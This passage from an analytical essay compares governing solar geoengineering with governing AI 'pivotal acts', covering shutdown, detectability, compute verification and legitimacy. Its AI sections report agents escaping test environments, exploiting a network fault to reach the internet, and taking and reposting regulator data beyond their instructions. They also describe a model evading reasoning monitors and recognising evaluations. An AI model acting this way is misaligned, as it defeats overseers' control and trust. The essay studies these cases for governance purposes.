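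The likelihood of such a disaster is very uncertain. Tang and Kemp cite estimates from 0.46 to 20.3 per cent for a severe solar storm in the next decade or so, and one model's estimate of 0.9 per cent a year for an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If that annual rate were right and stayed constant, the chance of such a war during a fifty-year phase-out would be 1 − 0.991^50, or about 36 per cent. One model is thin evidence, but even a third of that rate would give a chance of about 14 per cent.

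The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Parker and Irvine accept that a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could end SAI everywhere, and Tang and Kemp accept that the worst outcome would require both a global calamity and a large SAI programme. Parker and Irvine add that the collapse of farming or health care would also make a catastrophe worse, and nobody takes that as a reason to do without them. But unlike farming and health care, which people need, the amount of warming that SAI masks is a choice.

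Tang and Kemp therefore prefer small programmes to large ones, but they don't trust governments to keep them small. Modellers tend to study SAI that moderately reduces warming, while politicians are more likely to use it in an emergency, when they want a lot of cooling quickly. A government acting alone after a deadly heatwave would be one example.

### Switching off an AI model

An AI model that runs only on its developer's computers can be as easy to stop as a fleet of aircraft, because users reach it over the internet and the developer can withdraw it at any time. Businesses that depended on the model would suffer, but most could switch to another one.

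The developer of an open-weight model can take down the original files, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep running, copying and modifying it. Published training methods are at least as hard to withdraw, because people who have read them can use them to build new models. Unlike sulfate particles, which disappear within a couple of years, a downloaded model doesn't wear out. Better models will make an old one less attractive to customers, but they won't remove any ability it had at release to help somebody build a weapon.

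Even a model that stays on its developer's computers can have effects elsewhere. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that on September 20, OpenAI was training an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, on a search task. The agent exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

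OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and added two independent barriers to internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirmed in October that training had restarted with internet access barred.

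OpenAI also has a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it stops the models if it fails itself. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers building an off switch into their own programs.

This is much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to stop the job, and OpenAI must first notice a problem and recognise that it is serious. Stopping the job also cannot recall anything the model has already sent. In another incident that Condon describes, OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions by taking information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posting it elsewhere on the internet. That information was already public, but if it had been secret,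 switching off the agents would not have made it secret again.

Like Anthropic's later delay, OpenAI's pause applied only to its own models. President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so American competitors had no reason to expect the government to make them pause too.

### Keeping rivals stopped

An actor that used AI to stop every rival would have to decide whether anyone should be able to halt the act. The features that would make the act hard for opponents to defeat would also make it hard to undo. Suppose the actor released machines that destroyed GPUs. If it could call them off, governments would try to force it to do so. But if nobody could call them off, nobody could correct a mistake, such as machines that also destroyed the computers in hospitals.

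The effects of a pivotal act could still wear off. If the act destroyed chips, people would know how to make more, and the companies and governments that wanted AI before would still want it. Unless the act had settled the long-run outcome, whoever carried it out would have to keep finding and stopping new projects, much as a country using SAI would have to keep replacing the particles.

How quickly the danger returned after a lapse would depend on what the owner had been preventing. If the owner had destroyed chip factories, developers would need years to rebuild them. If the owner had only stopped people from training powerful models while the chip industry carried on, developers could start again with much better chips. If chip performance doubled every two years, chips would be sixteen times as powerful after an eight-year ban, and developers would also have eight years of new ideas about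 how to use them. Several developers might then build dangerous models at almost the same time, before anyone could restore the ban.

This rebound would resemble termination shock, since the ban would have hidden a growing capability in the way that SAI hides growing warming. But Parker and Irvine's remedy, which is for several countries to have the aircraft to continue SAI, wouldn't work for a pivotal act. It would require a second actor whose AI could also stop everyone else, which the act is supposed to prevent.

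Critch's pivotal process would do better in this respect. If many countries each monitored their own data centres, the failure of one government wouldn't end monitoring everywhere, though developers might move to the country where it had failed. The countries could also relax their limits in stages as alignment research advanced, much as SAI could be phased out slowly.

Even a ban that never lapsed might gain less time than its supporters expect. Some alignment researchers argue this with a scenario in which an AI permanently stops all competing projects, but pressure within the group that controls it forces the group to launch a second AI before anyone has thought hard enough about what it should aim for. This second AI will determine humanity's long-term future. In one version, it combines everyone's wishes using a formula with an unnoticed flaw. People live happily for centuries, but the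 AI gradually persuades them to accept a shrinking population, and humanity dies out over a few dozen generations without anyone minding.

The story assumes the internal pressure, so it shows only that a pivotal act could leave little time, not that it probably would. The pressure is plausible, though, because a developer would have reasons to hurry if governments were trying to seize its AI or its staff were close to splitting.

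Researchers disagreed about whether an act that gained so little time would still count as pivotal. One participant pointed out that people may not be able to tell beforehand whether an act would be pivotal. This uncertainty is the more serious problem, because a developer could take an enormous risk and learn afterwards that it had gained only a few months.

### The first critical try

A government using SAI could learn a lot before it was committed to continuing. Parker and Irvine recommend increasing the cooling slowly while monitoring its effects. While the cooling was no more than a few tenths of a degree, the government could stop at once if it discovered serious harm. At the pace of Horton and colleagues' scenario, reaching 0.4°C of cooling would take about eight years.

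Governments might learn less from those years than they would hope, because the effects of so little cooling can be hard to distinguish from natural variations in the weather. Tang and Kemp also warn that the free driver, the country that wants the most cooling, might increase it too quickly. But governments would at least have time to make mistakes and correct them.

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers won't have such a period once a mistake could be fatal. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that they must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can recover from mistakes with weaker systems, but nobody would survive a mistake with this one. He doesn't expect success with weaker systems to be a reliable guide, because a method that works on them may fail on a much more capable system that can do things they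 couldn't.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in 2022 that developers have to get the critical try right, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures beforehand. They can study smaller versions of the problem and test whether they understand what is happening inside a model. He thought the greater difficulty was that no institution forces a company to solve these problems before it builds something more powerful.

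OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers some support to both of them. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by redesigning its research network, which fits the idea that developers can learn from failures that people survive. Yet in September another model reached the internet through a fault in the network settings. Even after developers fix the faults that models have already exploited, a more capable model might find another.

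There may also be no single critical try. If AI becomes more capable in small steps, the first system that tries to escape human control may be barely able to do harm, and people might contain it with help from other AI systems. Developers could then increase capability in stages, much as a government could increase the cooling. This would make ordinary AI development less of an all-or-nothing gamble, but only if people noticed the early failures and were willing to stop.

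A pivotal act would gain much less from a gradual approach. The developer could test its AI on many smaller tasks, but disabling only a few rivals would not be enough, and trying the AI on one rival would warn all the others. The developer could also rehearse the whole act in a simulation, but the simulation would cover only the parts of the world that the developer had thought to include.

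## What outsiders can detect and check

A developer would rehearse on its own computers, so outsiders could not judge the rehearsal and might never hear of it. A government worried about another actor's plans would want to know whether an act was under way, who was responsible, what harm it had done, and whether the actor's safety assurances were true. Deterrence and treaties depend on at least some of these answers.

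### Noticing a spraying programme

A country could hardly hide a programme of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) big enough to change the climate. According to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, such a programme would take hundreds of specialised aircraft, each flying hundreds of times a year. If 300 aircraft each made 300 flights a year, they would average about 250 flights a day.

In *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) asked whether one state could secretly alter another's climate. They found that civilians in an uninvolved country could detect such a programme in either of two ways, long before it affected anybody's climate. Satellites that already monitor individual sources of sulfur pollution could pick up the plumes shortly after release, and observers could spot the aircraft.

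Satellites can also measure the haze after the plumes have spread out. At about 15 sunrises and 15 sunsets a day, SAGE III, an instrument on the International Space Station, measures how much particles dim the sunlight passing through the edge of the atmosphere. *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments* (Lange, Niemeier and colleagues, 2025) simulates what such an instrument would record if somebody released one or two million tonnes of sulfur a year over the equator. These would be small programmes, since cooling the world by 1°C would take roughly four to eight million tonnes by the figures the paper cites.

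The haze grew for about two years before levelling off. By then it stood out clearly from natural variation, even at the lower rate. It did not stand out clearly in the first month of the smaller programme, so a government relying on this method alone would have to wait for a clear signal.

Measuring the Earth's heat balance is a poorer method, because a small change is hard to detect in a large and variable flow of radiation. Yahav and colleagues estimate that the smallest detectable change is about 0.7 watts per square metre. The two programmes that Lange and colleagues simulated would cause changes of about 0.3 and 0.6 watts per square metre, so this method would detect neither.

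These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Lange and colleagues estimated natural variation using data from 2002 to 2004, when the stratosphere was unusually clear. *Detectability of solid particle injections into the stratosphere* (Lange, Dykema and colleagues, 2026) found that satellites could also detect five million tonnes a year of alumina or calcite, again compared with a nearly clear stratosphere. A referee objected that volcanic eruptions and increasingly frequent wildfire smoke have made the stratosphere much more variable over the past two decades. The referee also asked for the smallest release that an instrument could detect, which is more useful to a government than knowing whether it could detect one large amount. Reflective still lists that as a question for future research.

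Somebody could certainly hide a very small release. Legal Planet's *A Dangerous Disruption* (2023) describes a start-up that claims to have launched two weather balloons, each releasing a few grams of sulfur dioxide, which outsiders knew about because the company told them. NOAA (2024), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, described a network of balloons it was building to find amounts of aerosol that satellites miss, using a particle counter about the size of a lunchbox on each balloon. *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding* (Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well a proposed satellite could detect very weak stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI).

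Secret experiments of this size would not change the weather, but they would let a government test its equipment before anyone objected. Other countries would still have plenty of warning before a full programme, because the government would first need the aircraft.

### Working out who is responsible

Winds in the stratosphere carry particles around the world within weeks to a few months. If two countries are both spraying, outsiders can't work out how much each has contributed from ordinary measurements of the haze. But they can follow an aircraft back to its base, and only a handful of countries could build the fleet.

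Outsiders can also look for changes in the climate, though these take longer to detect. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) used a climate model to compare five ways of cooling the world to the same temperature. One released sulfur only at the equator, three released it at matching latitudes to the north and south, and the last adjusted releases at several latitudes to keep the cooling even.

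A simple statistical program, trained on two simulations of each strategy and tested on a third, tried to identify the strategy from each year's temperature, rainfall and sea ice. Guessing would be right one time in five. In its best year the program identified the strategy in 13 of the 15 simulations, but it became reliable only 8 to 14 years after spraying began. It did better with all the regions and measurements together than with any single one.

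Petchetti and Visioni cite studies by other researchers that answered easier questions sooner. After about five years, a computer program in one study could tell from land temperatures whether SAI was happening. In another, it took about two years to work out which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated, unilateral programme was using. Outsiders would therefore probably detect a country acting alone sooner than a group trying to balance the effects.

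These tests all took place in climate models, and the real climate may vary differently. Petchetti and Visioni used only one model and three simulations of each strategy. The tests also identify a strategy or a latitude, not the government responsible. Still, someone who knew the latitude and had pictures of the aircraft would have few suspects left.

### The proposal for labelled particles

On December 3, 2026, Kushnir and three co-authors argued in Lawfare that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools that any decision about SAI would need. The four had described such tools in May, in Yahav and colleagues' paper on joint programmes. Kushnir, Yahav and Amyad Spector work for Stardust, which develops the particles, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, consults for the company. SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* reports that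 Stardust has raised $75 million. The company would be well placed to sell particles of this kind if governments required them.

The May paper proposes measuring the particle layer with satellites and sampling flights, then calculating how much it cools the planet. Any country with suitable instruments could check the result without trusting whoever was spraying. The paper also proposes labelling the particles with harmless trace elements, so that a laboratory could tell which batch a sample came from even after winds had mixed the batches.

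Yahav and colleagues give an example with about 20 trace markers, each at one of ten levels. That allows 10^20 different labels. A large programme might produce 100 million batches a year, and if factories picked labels at random, the chance that any two batches matched would be about

(10^8)² / (2 × 10^20) = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. A cheat might copy somebody else's public label, so each factory would leave a second signature that only the coordinating authority and approved laboratories knew.

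Ordinary sulfate can't carry such a label, because the particles form in the air from a gas. The scheme's main weakness as a check on unilateral action is that a government that wanted to hide its part would use sulfur or leave out the label. Investigators could then tell that the particles came from outside the agreed programme. Yahav and colleagues accept that, for a small covert release, this narrows the list of suspects without identifying who was responsible. Volcanoes also produce unlabelled sulfate, which would complicate the search.

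Nobody has yet shown that the labels work in the stratosphere. The May paper suggests a trial in which two or three countries release small quantities and try to identify one another's particles. Stardust required scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. When the company finally published details, Marianna Linz, the head of research at Reflective, told SRM360 that the documents did not increase her confidence that the company would contribute meaningfully in the near future.

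The proposal to measure the layer is much stronger than the one to label it. Measurement works even if a government refuses to cooperate, and the simulations with ordinary sulfur show that it doesn't depend on Stardust's particles.

### Blaming a drought on the aerosols

Suppose a country sprays for five years and the monsoon then fails in a neighbouring region. Scientists would run climate models many times with and without the SAI, and compare how often such a drought occurred. They already use this method to study how greenhouse gases affect extreme weather.

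If a drought that severe has a 5 per cent chance in a normal year and SAI raises the chance to 10 per cent, about half of such droughts would not have happened without it. But nobody could say whether this particular drought was in that half. The neighbour may also find that one model puts the chance with SAI at 10 per cent and another puts it at 4 per cent, in which case SAI made the drought less likely. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

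SAI's effect on heatwaves is easier to identify, because heatwaves follow average temperature closely. According to SRM360's *Will Scientists Know if SRM Caused Extreme Weather?*, scientists will probably be confident about how SAI affected a heatwave but much less certain about a drought or a storm. After the 2022 floods in Pakistan, which affected about 33 million people, researchers concluded that climate change had made the heavy rain more likely, but their models differed widely on how much.

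More observations would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. Even confirming that SAI had reached its global temperature target could take a decade or two, according to *Assessing the performance of solar radiation management geoengineering simulations*, and confirming regional targets would take much longer. According to Lazard's collection, some uncertainty will always remain because the climate fluctuates chaotically on its own.

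Yahav and colleagues would avoid the problem by asking whether a country had exceeded an agreed amount of cooling. Instruments can measure that, and it would be hard to win compensation with a made-up claim. But a farmer whose crops failed in a drought would get no compensation if the programme had stayed within its limit, even if SAI had caused the drought. And a country acting alone would not have agreed to a limit, so there would be nothing to measure its cooling against.

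### What an AI project shows from outside

The nearest AI equivalent of the aircraft fleet is the data centre. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, often in one place. Governments can see the buildings and the power lines. Chip purchases are traceable too, because very few companies design the chips, manufacture them or make the machines that print them. They contrast these chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share and very hard to control.

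Outsiders who have counted a developer's chips still don't know what the chips are being used for. A better training method may exist only in code and a few researchers' heads. A trained model's weights are a file that a thief or an employee can copy. Developers can use a new model inside the company for months before customers hear of it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would most want to detect automated AI research, but from outside it may look like heavy chatbot use.

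An AI system's aims are even harder to determine. A government could learn an SAI programme's target temperature from the developer's plans or infer it from the dose, but even an AI developer may not know whether its model has learned the intended aims.

Outsiders could therefore see someone acquiring the means for a pivotal act, but they might not see the act begin. SAI would take years of flights to have a large effect on the climate, whereas an AI developer could secretly decide to disable its rivals and then do so without building anything new.

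The cause of the harm could be easier to establish afterwards than the cause of a drought, because chips don't all fail at once through natural variation. Computers also keep records, which is how OpenAI could give a timeline of the September incident in which a model reached the internet. But outsiders have those details because OpenAI published them, and a company with more to hide might not publish them. Less direct harms, such as lost jobs or a distorted election, would be hard to trace because economies and elections, like rainfall, vary anyway.

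Investigators might still struggle to name the culprit. A list of the companies and states with enough computing power would narrow the search, but attackers can route a cyberattack through other people's machines. If someone had stolen the model or it had acted against its developer's wishes, knowing who trained it wouldn't show who had decided to use it.

### Checking limits on computing

Chips are the most visible input to AI, so much of the research on verifying limits on AI starts with them. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, requirements that developers and cloud companies report how much computing they use for training, and ways to monitor what a data centre is doing without exposing its owner's secrets. Hardware could also enforce a limit, for example by allowing chips to connect only in small groups or by requiring several parties to approve a large training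 run before it starts.

A chip registry shows who has the chips but not whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also have to check which it is. For example, a developer might hand over a record of a training run, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the run to see whether the results matched. They would need to protect the developer's data and methods and make sure that the record covered every chip.

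Small errors in counting chips could matter. If a registry covered ten million chips and lost track of 1 per cent, 100,000 would be missing. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large projects needed thousands. The largest projects have grown since then, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would still be a serious breach.

Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If that requirement halved every year (again, only an example), then after five years a fixed limit would permit models that had once needed 32 times the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised models could be dangerous with little computing power, and that strict controls would give people more reason to smuggle chips or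 build their own supply.

The methods also varied widely in readiness in 2024. Some governments and companies were trying out the simpler ones, while other methods still needed basic research. Three of the survey's lead authors worked at OpenAI, which a reporting rule would cover, and the authors disagreed about which measures would be desirable.

Even perfect verification of training would not detect a pivotal act that used a model trained before the limit began. The developer would already have finished the stage that uses the most computing power and could keep the model for later use. Inspectors would also need to monitor how companies run their existing models, which is more intrusive and affects far more ordinary business.

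### Whether the system is safe enough to act with

A developer that wanted others to accept a pivotal act would have to persuade them that its AI would do what it was told even with the power to kill everyone. Methods for counting chips don't test this, so someone has to examine the model and the company that runs it.

The leading developers began letting outsiders check more in autumn 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

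In mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside an AI company is a real improvement on the company evaluating itself. They can see how staff use a model and ask about results that the company would not have publicized. But unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers, METR can mainly report what it finds. A delay in publishing that would be harmless for an ordinary product could also let a developer act before the public read the warning. Foreign governments might not trust the findings, since the companies choose whom to admit.

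Even assessors with complete access may be testing a model that can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*). These findings don't show that the model is hiding bad intentions, but they make good test results less reassuring.

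Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. If the model recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. If it could also recognise a real chance to seize power, even those 100 might not show what it would do with one.

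Assessors can try to make tests more realistic, or study what happens inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour. Both would help, but developers can't give a model a real chance to take over the world to see whether it declines. Testing SAI particles doesn't raise an equivalent problem. Independent laboratories can check them for toxicity or damage to ozone, and the particles don't behave differently because they are being tested.

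Of the four checks, identifying the likely actors is the most similar for SAI and AI, because both depend on equipment that few companies can make. The analogy also holds for detecting the build-up, but not for detecting the act itself. The difficulty of proving harm from SAI is a poor guide to AI, where a sudden attack might leave clear evidence but slower harms might not. The analogy hardly holds for checking assurances of safety, and the case for a pivotal act depends on that check most.

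## Who could authorise an act that affects everyone

If outside assessors could somehow confirm that a developer's AI would do exactly what it was told, they would have shown that the developer could carry out a pivotal act safely, but not that the developer had any right to do so. Similarly, testing a fleet of spraying aircraft well would not show that a government had the right to use it.

### Good results and the right to act

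An act is legitimate if whoever carries it out has the right to impose it on everyone else. Three common tests of this are whether the decision followed a fair procedure, with rules that existed beforehand and bound the people deciding; whether those affected consented, directly or through representatives; and whether the results were good.

An act that would prevent a catastrophe can still need the consent of the people it affects. Doctors may operate without consent to save an unconscious patient because the patient can't answer and would almost certainly have agreed, but they may not operate on a conscious adult who refuses, even if the operation would work. The world's governments can answer, and a country planning SAI would have years to ask them. An AI developer might have much less time, and asking about a specific plan would warn its rivals. It could still ask now, in general terms,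 whether anyone should ever do such a thing.

Somebody has to predict the results before the act, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason not to leave that prediction to whoever is most eager to act.

A fair procedure isn't enough either. A properly run vote could approve an amount of aerosol that ruins a small country's harvests. People not yet born, who can't vote, might have to keep the programme going. A government with a veto could also block SAI that would have saved millions of lives. If another country went ahead anyway and it worked, many people would forgive that country, much as a court may be lenient with someone who broke the law to save a life. But forgiving the act afterwards wouldn't mean it had been authorised, and it wouldn't give the next government permission to try the same thing.

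### What governments have agreed about SAI

No international body has the power to approve SAI. The closest thing to a global rule is a decision that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in 2010. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, but the United States has not. Under the decision, reproduced in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, governments should ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity goes ahead until there is enough science to justify it and the risks have been properly weighed. Small controlled studies are exempt if they are needed to gather specific data and someone has first assessed their possible environmental effects. A footnote defines geoengineering to include any large-scale technology that deliberately reduces sunlight and may affect biodiversity.

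Campaigners call this a moratorium, but the paragraph begins by inviting governments "to consider the guidance below", which is weak wording for a ban. Two years later, the parties noted that they had no common understanding of where a system of control would best be placed. In a later decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, they recalled that existing international law and the precautionary approach would still be "an incomplete basis for global regulation". In 2024 the parties reaffirmed the 2010 decision by consensus and urged governments to implement it, according to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering. So governments have repeatedly agreed to hold off on geoengineering, but they have never agreed on who could authorise it.

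They have also failed twice to agree on a study. In 2019 Switzerland and about a dozen other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly for an assessment of geoengineering technologies and how to govern them. The Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* describes how the draft went through several versions before its supporters gave up. Switzerland tried again in 2024, with Monaco and Guinea. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the original version asked only for an expert group to write a report on possible uses, risks and ethics. Opponents worried about health and the environment, and some thought the technology might let big polluters escape responsibility. UNEP's *Proposed clustering for draft resolutions and decisions* records that the draft was withdrawn on February 29, 2024.

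Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024) regards this as a missed chance for a global assessment drawing on many kinds of knowledge. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, instead emphasise that African countries used the negotiations to call for non-use. When the assembly next met, in December 2025, nobody tabled a resolution on solar geoengineering. On the sidelines, however, the African Group opened talks among interested countries on a non-use agreement, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)* (2025).

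### Whether to ban SAI or study it

The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement began with an open letter in 2022. It asks governments to stop funding the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, rule out deployment and oppose SAI as a policy option in international institutions. The campaign argues that today's international institutions can't govern planetary deployment fairly or effectively. If that is right, SAI fails the tests of procedure and consent even if it works as intended.

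In November 2026 an international group of legal, social and natural scientists added an argument from precaution, which the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises. International law requires states to take care not to cause harm, and precaution is part of that duty. It normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. The group argues that nobody can get that evidence safely for SAI, because only full-scale deployment would show how SAI affects the climate and ecosystems. It would therefore be wrong to develop SAI or test it outdoors, though ordinary atmospheric and climate research could continue unrestricted.

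The group also rejects the idea that giving people a role in governing research can substitute for giving them the power to decide. A coastal community might have a seat on an experiment's advisory panel and still have no say in whether its government later joins a global programme.

The argument against full-scale deployment is stronger than the argument against every outdoor test. A small release can't reveal how the monsoon would respond, but it can show how particles grow or react with ozone, and a bad result could be a reason to abandon SAI. The group's better reason for banning small tests is political: each one makes the next easier to justify. (Aarti Gupta, one of its members, also co-wrote the piece on the African countries, so these are not independent voices.)

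The UN Environment Programme took a different view in a working paper in May. It found that SAI and similar methods are not currently a viable response to climate change, but considered it prudent to continue research under globally coordinated oversight. Gruener, whose organisation Reflective promotes such research, thinks the world needs an organised plan even to rule SAI out. Reflective chose the 45 research activities in its roadmap by working backwards from that decision.

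A ban on research might also leave some countries vulnerable. Trish Lavery of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that a country that would never use SAI might still need to know how another country's programme was affecting it. Without its own scientists, it would have to rely on the government that was spraying, or on that government's rivals. This is a good argument for monitoring and modelling, which the Amsterdam group would mostly allow, but a much weaker one for outdoor tests, and it doesn't support building aircraft.

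### How a decision might be forced

In the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), Lavery's team presents four scenarios of how governments might have to decide before they feel ready. The scenarios are set in 2036, in a world where emissions have stayed close to their current path. More than 250 policymakers, scientists, campaigners and members of the public contributed through interviews and workshops, and 22 experts separately worked out which factors mattered most. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funded the project, describes the scenarios in *Who decides?* (2026).

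In one scenario, an agreement among countries to hold back from SAI comes under pressure. In another, a company prepares a large outdoor test. Its home government could probably allow or forbid the test, but other countries would have to live with the precedent. In a third, misinformation could destabilise an Arctic research programme. In the fourth, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify whether this is true.

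None of these scenarios begins with the world's governments deliberating over a target temperature. The company's test would seem to raise only a question about research, but it could largely settle whether to deploy. In the accusation scenario, the accuser might have to decide whether to retaliate before anyone knew if the accusation was true. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that politics, including rivalry and the cost of living, may drive such decisions more than climate science does.

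The same project ran three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other actors. The players could not agree on a framework for governing SAI in any of the simulations. Those playing governments used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and players often overlooked the scientists in the room. ARIA reports that countries that couldn't produce or check evidence could not take part on equal terms.

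Three games can't show that real governments would fail, especially since the organisers built them to reflect today's tensions. But the result is consistent with what happened at the UN Environment Assembly, where governments twice failed to agree even to commission a report.

### Voting on how much to cool

Even if governments did agree to decide together, they would need a rule for settling on an amount of cooling. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, proposes one. Each person has a preferred level of cooling, x, and the world gets some level y. The person's loss is

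λ(y − x) if there is too much cooling

(1 − λ)(x − y) if there is too little

The weight λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad overcooling is compared with undercooling. Weitzman suggests 3/4, which makes each degree too much three times as bad as each degree too little. He admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary, and says a more cautious person might choose 4/5 and a less cautious one 2/3.

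Under Weitzman's rule, raising the level of cooling takes at least a fraction λ of the votes, but lowering it takes only 1 − λ. If λ is 3/4, an increase needs the support of three-quarters of the voters, while a quarter can force a reduction. Weitzman proves that the level at which no further change can pass also minimises everyone's total loss.

Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling. Without a rule, the country that wants the most is the free driver and imposes 1.5°C on the rest. Under the rule, the countries start from zero and vote on 0.2°C. Four of the five (80 per cent) are in favour, so the proposal passes. Only three (60 per cent) want more than 0.2°C, so any further increase fails. The country that wants no cooling has 20 per cent of the votes but needs 25 per cent to return to zero, so the cooling stays at 0.2°C.

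We can compare the results by counting one point for each degree of cooling too little and three for each degree too much. At 0.2°C, the country that wanted no cooling loses 0.6 points, and the three that wanted more lose 0.2, 0.6 and 1.3, for a total of 2.7. At 1.5°C, the four countries that wanted less get a combined 4.6 degrees too much, so they lose 13.8 points. The table also shows the results with the weights reversed.

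| Cooling | Total loss if too much is three times as bad | Total loss if too little is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.2°C | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.4°C | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 0.8°C | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 1.5°C | 13.8 | 4.6 |

With Weitzman's weights, a complete ban is almost as good as the vote, and both are far better than leaving it to the free driver. If the weights are reversed, 0.8°C is best and the free driver does much less harm than a ban. Weitzman accepts that undercooling could be the greater danger in some circumstances. The rule can't settle the argument between the non-use campaign and its critics, because they disagree about which mistake is worse, and someone has to decide that before the voting starts. Ideally, he would have a constitutional convention choose λ long before SAI becomes a real threat, while countries are still unsure which side they will be on.

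The proof also assumes that everyone has the same λ, but a country whose farmers depend on a single monsoon may lose far more from a mistake than a rich country with good irrigation. Under the rule, a country that wanted no cooling also gets some anyway, without compensation.

The hardest problem is getting powerful countries to join. Weitzman suggests giving votes in proportion to population. India and China each have a little under a fifth of the world's people, so neither could block an increase alone, but together they could. The United States would have about 4 per cent of the votes, although Horton and colleagues count it as one of only two countries that could carry on with SAI against serious opposition. Weitzman says he has no good answer to why a country would accept such a limit on its sovereignty. But he thinks an agreement would be slightly easier to reach than one on emissions,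 because SAI is cheap enough that countries wouldn't have to argue first about who pays.

### A vote on a pivotal act

A pivotal act has no dose to vote on. If it must either disable every rival or fail, the only choice is whether to go ahead. Weitzman's weights can still give an answer. Let s be the share of people who want the act. Going ahead imposes it on the 1 − s who don't, at a cost of λ(1 − s), and holding back costs (1 − λ)s. Going ahead is better only if

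s > λ

With λ at 3/4, more than three-quarters of the world would have to be in favour.

The countries in the climate example disagree about how warm they want the world to be, but people voting on AI would mainly disagree about the facts, since almost everyone wants to survive it. Yudkowsky would accept nearly even odds of mass death because he expects extinction otherwise. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent would call that gamble insane. Both want humanity to survive, and adding up their preferences would not show which of them was right about the risk.

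Voters would also rely on the same few sources (the developer, a handful of outside assessors and their own government), because most people can't judge whether an AI is aligned. If the assessors had missed something, a 90 per cent majority could repeat their mistake.

The right value of λ is also unclear. The act might kill everyone if it went wrong, but so might somebody else's AI if people wrongly refused the act. Someone who thinks both mistakes would end in extinction has no reason to treat one as three times worse than the other, so a bare majority would be enough. But a mistaken refusal often leaves time to reconsider, while a mistaken act might not, which is a reason to keep the threshold high.

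The bigger loss in applying Weitzman's voting system to an irreversible pivotal act is its rule for reductions. Under that rule, people who came to regret SAI would need only a quarter of the votes to reduce it, which makes it less frightening to agree to a little. An irreversible pivotal act couldn't be scaled back, so opponents would get only one vote, before there was evidence of its effects.

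The main idea that carries over from geoengineering to AI is that people proposing a drastic act should need more support than those opposing it, and that everyone should set the threshold before they know who will be able to act. No institution has set such a threshold for AI.

### What American law says about frontier AI

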